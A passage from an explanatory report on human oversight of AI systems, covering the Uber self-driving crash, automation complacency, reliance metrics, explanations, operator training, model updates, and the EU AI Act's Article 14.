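| About 2 | Had not predicted a collision | Was looking down at the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car in time |
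| 1.2 | Determined that a collision was imminent, but held back the brakes | Was looking down |
| About 1 | Was still holding back the brakes | Looked up |
| 0.02 | Had not prevented the collision | Began to steer |

The software kept switching its label for the woman between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it never predicted her path correctly. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond.

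The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Operators doing this kind of work get little feedback about their attention, because on an uneventful trip looking away has the same result as watching the road.

The NTSB calls the problem automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It cites 1982 research by Davies and Parasuraman, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, and other studies that found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control. Supervisors can therefore get worse at catching failures as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 80 of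 the failures, so 20 get through. If engineers cut the failures to 50 but the supervisor then catches only half of those, 25 get through.

The operator in the Uber crash was streaming a television show on her phone, so the crash alone doesn't show that a conscientious operator would have lost attention in the same way. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also held Uber responsible for making that distraction more likely and more dangerous. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per test car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

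After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a camera can detect that an operator is watching a phone, but not whether an operator who is facing the road has understood what is happening there.

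### What false alarms do to the response

Uber's engineers also had to deal with false alarms, so they had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the hazard was false or had resolved itself. They counted on the operator to act if it was real, which made safety depend on the operator's attention. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

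A person who has dealt with many false alarms may start to respond late, or may clear alarms without reading them. This is under-reliance, and Ibrahim and colleagues list distrust after past errors among its causes. It can be a sensible response to experience. In the inspection example with 100,000 images, only 90 of the 5,085 flags showed a real defect, so an inspector who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 98% of the time but would miss every defect the model had found.

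Telling such an inspector to take alarms more seriously is unlikely to work for long, because the next 20 flags will probably all be false. The company has to change what the inspector experiences, for example by having a second program screen the flags or by sorting them so that the likeliest defects come first. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but could increase omissions, since people who get few alarms may assume all is well when there is no alarm.

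### Two measures of reliance

To measure reliance, researchers can ask a person for an answer, show them the system's advice and let them answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two measures that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts wrong switches to correct advice:

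relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who starts right resists wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong

Suppose an operator and a system disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lane is blocked. The system is right in 60 cases and the operator in 40.

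| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator switches | 45 | 24 |
| Operator keeps the first answer | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The operator followed 45 of the system's 60 correct outputs, a relative AI reliance of 75%, and rejected 16 of its 40 wrong ones, a relative self-reliance of 40%. This gave 45 + 16 = 61 right answers, one more than the 60 from always following the system. The gain was small because the operator also rejected 15 correct outputs.

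If the system is right in a share a of the disagreements, the share of final answers that are right is

a × relative AI reliance + (1 − a) × relative self-reliance

The same operator can make a better system's results worse. Suppose the system were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements and the operator's two rates stayed the same. The operator would accept 60 of the 80 right outputs and reject 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so 68 final answers would be right, compared with 80 from always following the system. However, this count treats all errors as equally serious. If each of the 8 blocked errors would have sent a car past a loading school bus, and each of the 20 rejected right outputs only made a car wait, the operator would be well worth having.

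Neither measure covers cases in which the person and the system start with the same wrong answer. If the model and the operator both miss a cyclist, there is no disagreement to count. An operator could therefore score well on both measures and still make many omission errors. An organization has to insert known hazards to find those errors, as in inspection.

### Wrong cues in a drone experiment

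Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested how people respond to wrong AI advice under time pressure. They analysed data from 17 people who watched a virtual landscape from a simulated drone and had to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A marker around the object was red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if it did not. The participants knew the AI could be wrong. They had 2.5 seconds to press a button, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each person completed 300 trials, half in daylight and half in the dark.

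The researchers then combined individual answers into teams on a computer. In the dark, these were the shares of correct majority votes:

| Team size | All trials | Colour right | Colour wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% | 91.7% | 46.5% |
| 8 | 89.4% | 99.0% | 42.7% |

These figures imply that the colour was wrong in about one trial in six. Larger teams did better overall but worse when the colour was wrong. A majority vote cancels errors only if people make them independently, and here everyone saw the same misleading marker. A second reviewer should therefore judge independently, as in the double inspection of images.

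When the colour was wrong, the participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The correlation was only 0.16, and even the most confident answers were right only about 58% of the time. Giving more weight to confident members raised the accuracy of eight-person teams to 54.4%.

Baker and colleagues propose using brain activity instead. When a classifier trained on electrical signals recorded before the button press weighted each person's vote, the eight-person teams reached 68.3% accuracy in these cases, still below the 82.6% that the best individual reached without such help. Each team member would also have to wear a cap with 32 electrodes.

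The experiment is good evidence that a coloured marker can lead people to a wrong answer without any persuasive text. It can't show how often people gave up a correct judgement, because they never answered before seeing the marker, and some would have been wrong in the dark even without it. The team members also never talked to each other. In a real control room, someone who had seen the object clearly might have persuaded the rest, or a confident but mistaken colleague might have misled more of them.

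### Whether explanations correct reliance

Designers often hope that people will reject bad advice if they can see the reasons for it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, after which they could change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also use a dashboard with charts or one of three chat programs to explore explanations, such as which details of the application mattered most or what change would have reversed the prediction.

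| What participants saw | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Final answers right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the user's own criteria | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

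People who saw explanations resisted wrong advice much less often. They also tended to accept correct advice more often, but the increase over seeing the prediction alone was statistically significant only for the scripted chat. The explanations made people more willing to follow the system but not much better at judging when to follow it. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have achieved by always following the prediction.

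The group with the language model took nearly three times as long as the group with no explanations and resisted wrong advice least. It was also worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying which details had driven the predictions. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Since the system was wrong in about three of the ten cases, each person had at most a few chances to resist wrong advice, and individual results varied widely. The participants were mostly laypeople reading tables, so the exact percentages may not apply to a trained operator looking at a photograph.

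*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) seemed to extend the finding to drones. In the study, 57 people with experience of AI reviewed 20 alerts from a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. The program was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. Participants had no explanation, a dashboard or a chat program based on the language model Llama. They reportedly resisted wrong advice in 57% of cases without an explanation, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chat program. They also rated the chat program slightly more useful than the dashboard, at 4.10 compared with 3.90.

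These reliance figures should not count as independent evidence, because they are the same as those from the loan experiment. In the drone study's table of reliance and accuracy, 13 of the 15 averages, all 15 standard deviations and all five test statistics match He and colleagues' results for the corresponding groups to the last digit. The two averages that differ are both for accuracy. Two experiments with different people, tasks and group sizes would practically never produce such a match.

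The test statistics also fit the loan experiment much better. For resistance to wrong advice, both papers report a value of 38.26. Differences of the published size would produce roughly that value with the loan experiment's 306 people in five groups, but only about 10 with the drone study's 57 people in three. The drone paper doesn't explain the match, which could come from an error in preparing the table. Until Nguyen and colleagues publish their data or a correction, nobody can tell from this table how drone operators respond to a conversational assistant.

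Other research is more divided on whether explanations help people catch errors. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), a paper on explanations written by VLMs, cites several studies in which plausible explanations led people to accept wrong predictions. It also cites one on question answering that suggests explanations can help people spot errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the answer easier to check.

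The time it takes to check an output could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model misreads 5% of pressure gauges and each undetected error adds ten minutes of work. A check that catches every error saves 30 seconds on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than that. An inspector who has to read a paragraph and search for the photograph may reasonably skip the check. If the software shows an enlarged picture of the gauge beside the reading, checking takes a few seconds.

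The explanations in the loan experiment didn't make the model's prediction easier to check, because a chart of the details that most influenced it doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. The enlarged picture of the gauge lets the inspector check the model's answer against the picture, even if the model's written reasons don't reflect how it reached that answer. The picture could still mislead if the model enlarged the wrong gauge, so the inspector also needs to see where it came from in the full photograph.

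*Believing without Seeing* proposes showing users scores for an explanation's quality, including how faithfully it describes the picture, and reports that this reduces over-reliance. Such scores could save time by directing people to doubtful explanations. But if a model calculates the score and makes the same mistake about the picture as the explanation does, the wrong explanation may get a high score.

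In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that developers should put less effort into explaining opaque models and more into having experts test their outputs against real-world results. Such tests can help an organization decide whether to use a model at all, but an operator can't use them to determine whether a particular answer about one dark photograph is right. Explanations don't protect against most omissions either, because a system can't explain a hazard it hasn't detected.

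### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence display is quick to read, but to use it well, operators also need to know how often they themselves are right. Ventura and colleagues cite research that makes the same point. Suppose a model's calibrated confidence that a lane is clear is 80%. An operator who judges such pictures correctly 95% of the time should usually keep their own answer, while one who is right 60% of the time should usually follow the model.

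Their experiment shows how hard such numbers are to use. A representative sample of 418 people in the UK rated AI predictions for 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with a melanoma score, a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, and a reliability score, which measured how similar the picture was to the model's training images. The scores could conflict. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was 11, meaning that the model strongly indicated cancer in a picture unlike those it was trained on.

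Five groups received different introductions to the system. Only one introduction reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. It disclosed a weakness: slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the result. The match did not steadily improve with practice over the 15 cases, and it depended more on which set of cases a person saw than on the introduction. Everyone saw the scores, so the study can't show whether they helped or hurt. It also measured ratings, not decisions, and a person who rates a prediction as doubtful may still follow it.

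Ventura and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were often influenced more by the accuracy they observed than by the system's stated accuracy or confidence. An operator who has just seen three wrong answers marked "90% confident" will probably discount the fourth, even if the display is well calibrated over thousands of cases. If it isn't well calibrated, ignoring it may be the right response. Among the VLMs tested as robot monitors, InternVL was often more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, so showing its confidence would have drawn people's attention away from its mistakes.

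A written warning may be safer than a precise percentage that nobody has validated. For example, "The camera view is partly blocked" gives the operator a reason to look again and something specific to check. The developer still has to test how often the warning appears when it should, because operators who learn to expect it may take its absence as proof that the view is clear.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

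Designers can also hide the system's answer until the person has committed to their own. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance and sometimes improved how well people and AI performed together. The person has to look at the evidence before the advice can influence what they notice. Deciding first should also help with omissions, as in inspection.

Deciding before seeing a system's prediction doesn't ensure that people keep a correct answer. Everyone in the loan experiment by He and colleagues decided first, and the group with the language model still gave up about nine in ten of its right answers when the system was wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the prediction immediately, so its results don't show how much worse that would have been.

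Deciding first also takes time. In the earlier staffing example, 3,000 cars each sent 2.4 requests an hour, and 30-second answers kept 60 of the 70 remote assistants busy. If deciding first added ten seconds to every answer, the work would require 80 assistants, and with only 70 the queue would keep growing. If the company used the method only for the most dangerous tenth of requests, such as those about school buses, about 62 assistants would be busy. A driver with two seconds to brake can't use the method, and an inspector who uses it to catch omissions has to look at every image, which took about 20 times as long in the inspection example.

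If there is time, the software should save the person's first answer even if they later change their mind. A company could then send dangerous disagreements to a second person who sees the original images but not the system's answer or the first person's. People may not realize they have abandoned a correct judgement, but the saved answer lets a colleague recover it before the machine moves.

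## Teaching operators when to rely on the model

An operator who knows only a model's average accuracy can't tell which of its answers to doubt. Suppose a drone's model is correct on 97.5% of daylight pictures but only 60% of pictures taken at dusk, and a fifth of all pictures are taken at dusk. Its average accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that the operator is right 85% of the time in either light. If they know only the model's average, their best choice is to always follow it, which leaves 100 errors in 1,000 pictures. If they know about the dusk problem, they can follow the model by day and their own judgement at dusk, which leaves 50 errors.

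Training has to cover the conditions in which a particular model fails, and the operator must be able to recognize those conditions without already knowing the right answer. For example, an operator who learns that the model often overlooks pedestrians in deep shadow knows to check shadowed areas. Learning only that the model fails when it overlooks a pedestrian wouldn't help, because the operator would already have to know the pedestrian was there.

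Much of the evidence on how to teach operators when to rely on a model goes back to two studies from a group at MIT, published in 2021 and 2023. Neither study used a current VLM.

### Learning from selected examples

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) assumes that people start with a habit for using an AI system, such as asking it whenever they feel unsure. After seeing an example in which the habit fails, they apply the lesson to similar cases and keep the habit everywhere else. The teacher therefore looks for a small set of examples whose lessons correct as many bad decisions as possible. The algorithm builds this set by repeatedly adding the example that would remove the most errors, together with a group of similar cases to which its lesson applies.

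To teach well, the algorithm needs data on where people make mistakes, as well as where the AI does. In simulations with 30 teaching examples, learners' accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best possible when the algorithm had full information. Without data on the learner's errors, the gap was 13.5 points, not much better than the 16.7 points for learners who had no lessons. A company that records only its model's mistakes may therefore lose most of the benefit of the lessons.

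Each lesson for the human participants had four steps:

1. The person answers a question or hands it to the AI.
2. The software reveals the correct answer, the AI's answer and which of the two parties should have handled the question.
3. It shows two contrasting examples that mark the limits of the group, along with words typical of it.
4. The person writes a rule for similar cases, such as "the AI is good at soccer".

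In the experiment, 150 crowdworkers in three groups of 50 answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was either always right or always wrong on each of 11 topics, so participants had clear rules to discover. After nine lessons, participants took a 15-question test without feedback, in which the AI was wrong about eight questions. They had to decide whether to hand each question over to the AI without seeing its answer. An untaught group could see that answer, which gave them information the taught group lacked.

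Half of the taught group, 25 people, correctly identified where the AI succeeded and failed. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. With a simpler method, which highlighted influential words, only 14 of 50 found the right rules. These are the test scores, which measure how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100:

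| Group | All questions | Answered by the person | Handed to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, all participants | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught, found the right rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, did not find them | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |
| Untaught, saw the AI's answer | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

Overall, the taught group did no better than the untaught one. People who found the right rules scored nine points higher than those who didn't, but that may just be because they were more careful.

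The last column is the most worrying. The AI alone scored 46.7, so someone who handed questions over to it at random would have scored about that on those questions. People who had written the right rules scored only 53.4, although following those rules would have brought them close to 100 on the topics they had studied. Mozannar and colleagues note that participants often didn't follow their own rules. A training course should therefore test what operators decide, not just whether they can recite the rules.

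### Rules in plain language

Since so many people drew the wrong lesson from the examples, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write the rules. Their method, IntegrAI, first collects people's decisions with and without the AI's help. It then represents each case as a point, placing similar cases close together, and searches for regions where one instruction, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent many errors:

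gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the instruction

The developers can set limits on a region's size and require that the same instruction be right for most of the cases in it.

A language model then drafts a description of the region from captions for 15 images inside it and five outside. The software finds the outside image that fits the draft best and the inside image that fits it worst, and the language model revises the draft to account for them. In one illustration, the first draft described highways at night, but a busy city street also matched it, so the model changed the description to uncongested highways at night.

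Before using the AI, participants practised the task and read a card showing the AI's accuracy, overall and by condition. In each lesson, they judged an example with the AI's answer on screen and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule and looked through other cases from the region. The software repeated any lesson they got wrong.

In the image task, people had to decide whether a picture contained a traffic light, and some of the conditions on the card were useless to an operator. The card listed the AI's accuracy as 90% for pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62% for one to four and 86% for none, but anyone who could sort the pictures this way would not need the AI. It also listed an accuracy of 75% for daytime or overcast weather, a condition that was easier to apply.

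In the traffic-light experiment, people judged blurred road photographs with help from a conventional object detector. Each condition had 50 participants, who judged 20 images each:

| Condition | Correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | 5.4 s |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 s |
| Practice and feedback, without written rules | 80.4% | 6.8 s |
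| Full lessons | 82.6% | 5.9 s |
| Full lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 7.6 s |
| Recommendations on screen, no lessons | 81.4% | 8.7 s |

The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over the group that had the AI but no lessons. This was the only statistically significant improvement over that group (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). The trained group scored 4.1 points higher than people working alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

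Showing the recommendations during the test seems to have cancelled much of the benefit of the lessons. Participants who had both lessons and recommendations pressed the "Use AI" button for 66.5% of the images, compared with 25.5% for those who had only the lessons. The participants who had both were about as accurate as the AI alone. They may have let the recommendations replace their own judgement.

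In the question-answering experiment, the lessons did not improve accuracy. People answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 were right 75.0% of the time without lessons and 74.4% with them. GPT-3.5 alone was right 72.9% of the time, and people alone 52.8%. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that because the AI was 20 points more accurate, people had little to gain from ignoring it. GPT-3.5's explanations also often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to be careful.

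### Later tests of the method

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons failed for exam questions. They began with two measures of whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

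Suppose a model makes 200 errors on 2,000 images, and 60 of the errors are among 150 images of rain at night. The rule "be careful in rain at night" covers 30% of the errors, and its error ratio is 60 errors to 90 correct answers, or 0.67. If 190 of the errors are among 1,700 outdoor images, "be careful outdoors" covers 95% of them, but its error ratio is only 0.13, and an operator who followed it would doubt 85% of the images.

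Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of questions that the model got wrong at least a third of the time (an error ratio of at least 0.5). They found such groups among the exam questions, so a lack of patterns to teach does not explain why the lessons failed. In a separate set of school mathematics problems, five groups accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors, but the more capable GPT-4o had only one such group, with 11.2% of its errors. If VLMs follow the same trend, most of a good model's errors could fall outside every rule available to teach its operator. A lower threshold or a different way of grouping the cases might reveal more patterns.

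IntegrAI was weaker at describing the patterns. Its descriptions never averaged more than 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the known patterns. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

The study then tested the 2023 rules by asking 20 people whether they would use the AI for each exam question, without having to answer it themselves. After the lessons, 18 of them predicted the AI's failures better. This measure can detect learning that final accuracy misses, because someone may know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. A remote assistant in that position needs a colleague to pass the question to.

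The result is encouraging but weak. Participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw the same questions before and after the lessons, and the study had no untaught group for comparison. Their predictions also got worse in four of the 15 question categories. On moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied rules to questions the rules didn't fit.

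People can also learn a model's weaknesses by working with it, though perhaps too slowly for dangerous work. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players who competed alongside language-model teammates. On questions that teams first answered alone before seeing two AI answers, their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Players chose their AI teammates again for each round, so part of the improvement may have come from choosing better ones.

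In another part of the game, teams could silence an AI that answered too rashly. They did so later than ideal in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points. A remote operator who learns the same way could cause a crash before discovering the model's weakness, which is a good reason to train operators before they start.

### A training sequence for a remote assistant

These findings suggest a training course for remote assistants who see a model's suggestion while deciding whether a stopped bus has active signals. The same steps would suit drone operators judging possible clues.

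| Step | What the trainee does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | Watches a recorded scene and saves an answer | Part of each lesson in 2021, but only of the opening practice in 2023; not tested separately |
| Right and wrong advice | Sees the model's suggestion and gives a final answer | Part of the 2023 lessons only, since the 2021 lessons showed the AI's answer afterwards; the best mix of cases is inferred |
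| Immediate feedback | Learns the right answer, reads the rule and compares similar scenes | Direct evidence for the complete lesson, from the traffic-light experiment |
| Test on unseen conditions | Judges scenes from new places and weather, without feedback | Inferred, since the existing results are inconclusive |

The course should include scenes in which the model agrees with the trainee's mistake. Gor and colleagues reported that when one AI teammate agreed with a quiz team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A trainee who only sees scenes in which the model disagrees with them gets no practice at questioning a suggestion that matches their first impression.

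Many of the model's suggestions in the training course have to be wrong, or trainees will see too few failures to learn from. Seeing so many errors could make them distrust the model afterwards, so the instructor should tell them how often it errs in normal operation. One bad suggestion may reduce trust less than it seems to. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with AI recommendations about images, people changed their estimates in 10.7% of cases just after a recommendation that contradicted a strong belief, compared with 22.0% of other cases. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people, rounds and starting beliefs, the difference was under one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

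Training should combine feedback with the written rule. In the traffic-light experiment, practice and feedback alone did not significantly raise accuracy. That condition also used a different method to choose its examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much the written rule contributed.

The final test matters most because trainees will eventually see something on a street that no lesson covered. In the 2021 experiment, the lessons left out two of the 11 topics. The questions that people handed to the AI scored 43 on those topics and 51 on the studied ones, but the margin of error for the unseen topics was 17 points either way. The course should teach trainees to judge the images themselves when a scene matches no rule, and to pass the question on if they can't.

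The company should score responses to right and wrong suggestions separately, since a trainee who rejects everything would score perfectly on the wrong ones. The test also needs enough wrong suggestions to give a reliable estimate. If a trainee rejects 16 of 20, their true rejection rate could be from about 60% to 95%. With 100 wrong suggestions, the margin of error shrinks to about eight points either way. Short refresher sessions would probably help too, since bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved people's detection of rare ones in visual-search experiments.

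### When an update makes the rules wrong

A model can become more accurate on average and still start to fail where operators have learned to trust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) with a game in which people labelled objects as defective or not. Players could accept the AI's answer, which earned a little money if it was right and lost four times as much if it was wrong, or get the correct answer for no reward. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern players could discover, such as failing on blue squares.

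After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it introduced new ones, they earned less than with the old version, because they had to learn the AI's pattern of errors again.

The study's compatibility score measures this risk:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

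An invented example with 1,000 street scenes shows what a high score can hide:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version gets 720 of the old version's 800 correct answers right, so its compatibility is 90%. Suppose the operators had learned exactly where the old version failed, so they accepted its 800 correct answers, corrected the other 200 and let no errors through. If they keep the same habits after the update, 80 errors get through, even though the new version makes 50 fewer errors overall. They also waste effort checking 130 answers that are now correct.

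When Bansal and colleagues retrained ordinary prediction programs on more data, the compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%, although every program improved overall. The old versions had learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000, so a routine update would probably change less. A developer can reduce new errors by penalizing them during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. A customer whose supplier updates the model in the cloud can't add that penalty.

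People may not notice that an update has made a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava, then judged whether the updated agent was better. They tended to assume that their corrections had helped. They judged more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in a situation where their performance differed most, especially if the update had done harm. A company could similarly show operators the old and new models' answers to the same street scene. It would also have to tell them how common such scenes are, because the most striking difference may be rare.

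Written notes about an update may not be enough. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that users often can't understand how or why an update has changed a system, and that better reports, explanations and compatible updates each have limits. He also notes that two copies of a system may diverge if their owners update them separately. An operator who moves between sites with different copies would need different rules at each for when to rely on the system.

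To detect a problem, the company can run every new version on a fixed set of scenes, sorted by the conditions in the training course, before operators see the output. The important cases are those the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the supplier updates the model without notice, the company has to run the set regularly, perhaps every day. It also needs many scenes per condition, because finding no new errors in 30 scenes only rules out a rate of new errors above about 10%.

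No study in this area establishes how many new errors should trigger retraining operators, so the threshold has to depend on the possible harm. If the new version misreads even one school bus in conditions where operators trust it, the company should tell them before their next shift and keep the old version if it can. If an update only fixes a known weakness, operators still need to drop the rule that told them to distrust the model there, or they will keep rejecting correct answers, but this is usually less urgent. If the new errors follow no pattern, there is no rule to teach, so the company has to reject the update or have operators check more of the answers.

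### Keeping the skill to work without the model

A rule such as "judge for yourself at dusk" helps only if the operator can still judge a picture taken at dusk. Operators who accept the model's answer for most scenes get little practice at reading them, and remote operators may get even less practice at driving. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) expects remote operators to help only in exceptional cases. If 70 operators share seven takeovers a week, each drives about once every ten weeks.

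None of the studies in this section measures how quickly operators lose these skills, so any practice schedule is an inference. A company can monitor the loss by regularly testing operators on scenes without the model's answer. With 100 scenes at the start of the job and 100 of similar difficulty later, it could probably detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85%, but not one from 95% to 92%.

The skills operators need also depend on the job. A remote assistant mainly has to interpret a scene and understand what the software will do with the answer, while a remote driver also has to steer despite the delay. Shi and colleagues describe a third job, remote intervention, in which the operator releases a stopped vehicle, orders a safe stop or sounds the horn without driving. This operator needs to know when it is safe to let the vehicle move.

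*Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) reports that ordinary driving experience isn't enough for remote driving. Its trainees, who had held a licence for years, first learned to operate the system, starting on private ground and practising special manoeuvres. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) explains that they then learned the area where they would drive, including places with a weak network connection. A safety driver sat in the vehicle throughout. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) analyses more than 14,000 km of such training in Las Vegas and follows each driver up to 800 km of experience. The 800 km limit is a cutoff for the analysis and doesn't show how much practice is enough.

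Research on remotely operated ships offers the broadest list of skills. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists supervision, diagnosing anomalies, emergency control, communication, knowledge of the collision rules and coordination with people nearby. It also says operators should still be able to check the system's performance independently. They should prove their competence in simulators with failing sensors, delayed communications, several vessels to supervise and sudden handovers, because completing a course isn't enough. If an operator works with a VLM, the certificate should also name the model version used in the test, so that the company knows to check whether the certificate is still valid after an update.

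## What the law requires of human oversight

A well-trained operator can still fail if the company gives them too little time or too many vehicles to oversee. The EU, California and a UN forum on vehicle rules have each set some minimum conditions for oversight. These conditions depend on what a system does and which product contains it, so the same VLM can fall under one law in a water plant and another in a truck.

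### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds in the oversight measures or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five abilities that overseers must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The earlier evidence suggests why a VLM can make each of them difficult:

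| What the overseer must be able to do | Difficulty with a VLM |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | An update in the cloud can change the limits |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | People who know it can be wrong may still follow it |
| Interpret its output correctly | Its written reason may not explain its decision |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | The person first has to notice that it is wrong |
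| Stop it in a safe state | A stopped car can block an ambulance |

The requirement on over-reliance is probably the weakest of the five, because knowing about over-reliance does little to prevent it. In the drone experiment, participants knew that the coloured markers could be wrong and were still misled by them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many flags an inspector must check in an hour and whether inspectors judge the image before seeing the model's answer. Those decisions may well affect over-reliance more than an on-screen warning does.

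Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it sets no response time, staffing level or maximum error rate. That flexibility makes sense for a law that covers many kinds of system, but it leaves open what counts as enough. Other articles add duties on risk management, record keeping, accuracy and robustness, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. An inspector from a public authority could confirm in minutes that a stop button works, but testing whether overseers notice wrong outputs would require inserting known errors and counting how many they catch.

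The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Article 14 doesn't require a second person for any other use, even when a wrong answer could be dangerous.

### Which robots and vehicles it reaches

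The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier. It moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The European Commission had proposed linking the start to the readiness of the supporting rules, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

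| Use of the AI | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|
| Safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity | From December 2027 |
| Dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities | From December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as a lift | From August 2028 |
| Safety component of a factory robot or other machinery | No, machinery law applies |
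| Driving a car or truck | No, vehicle law applies |
| Flying a drone | No, aviation law applies |

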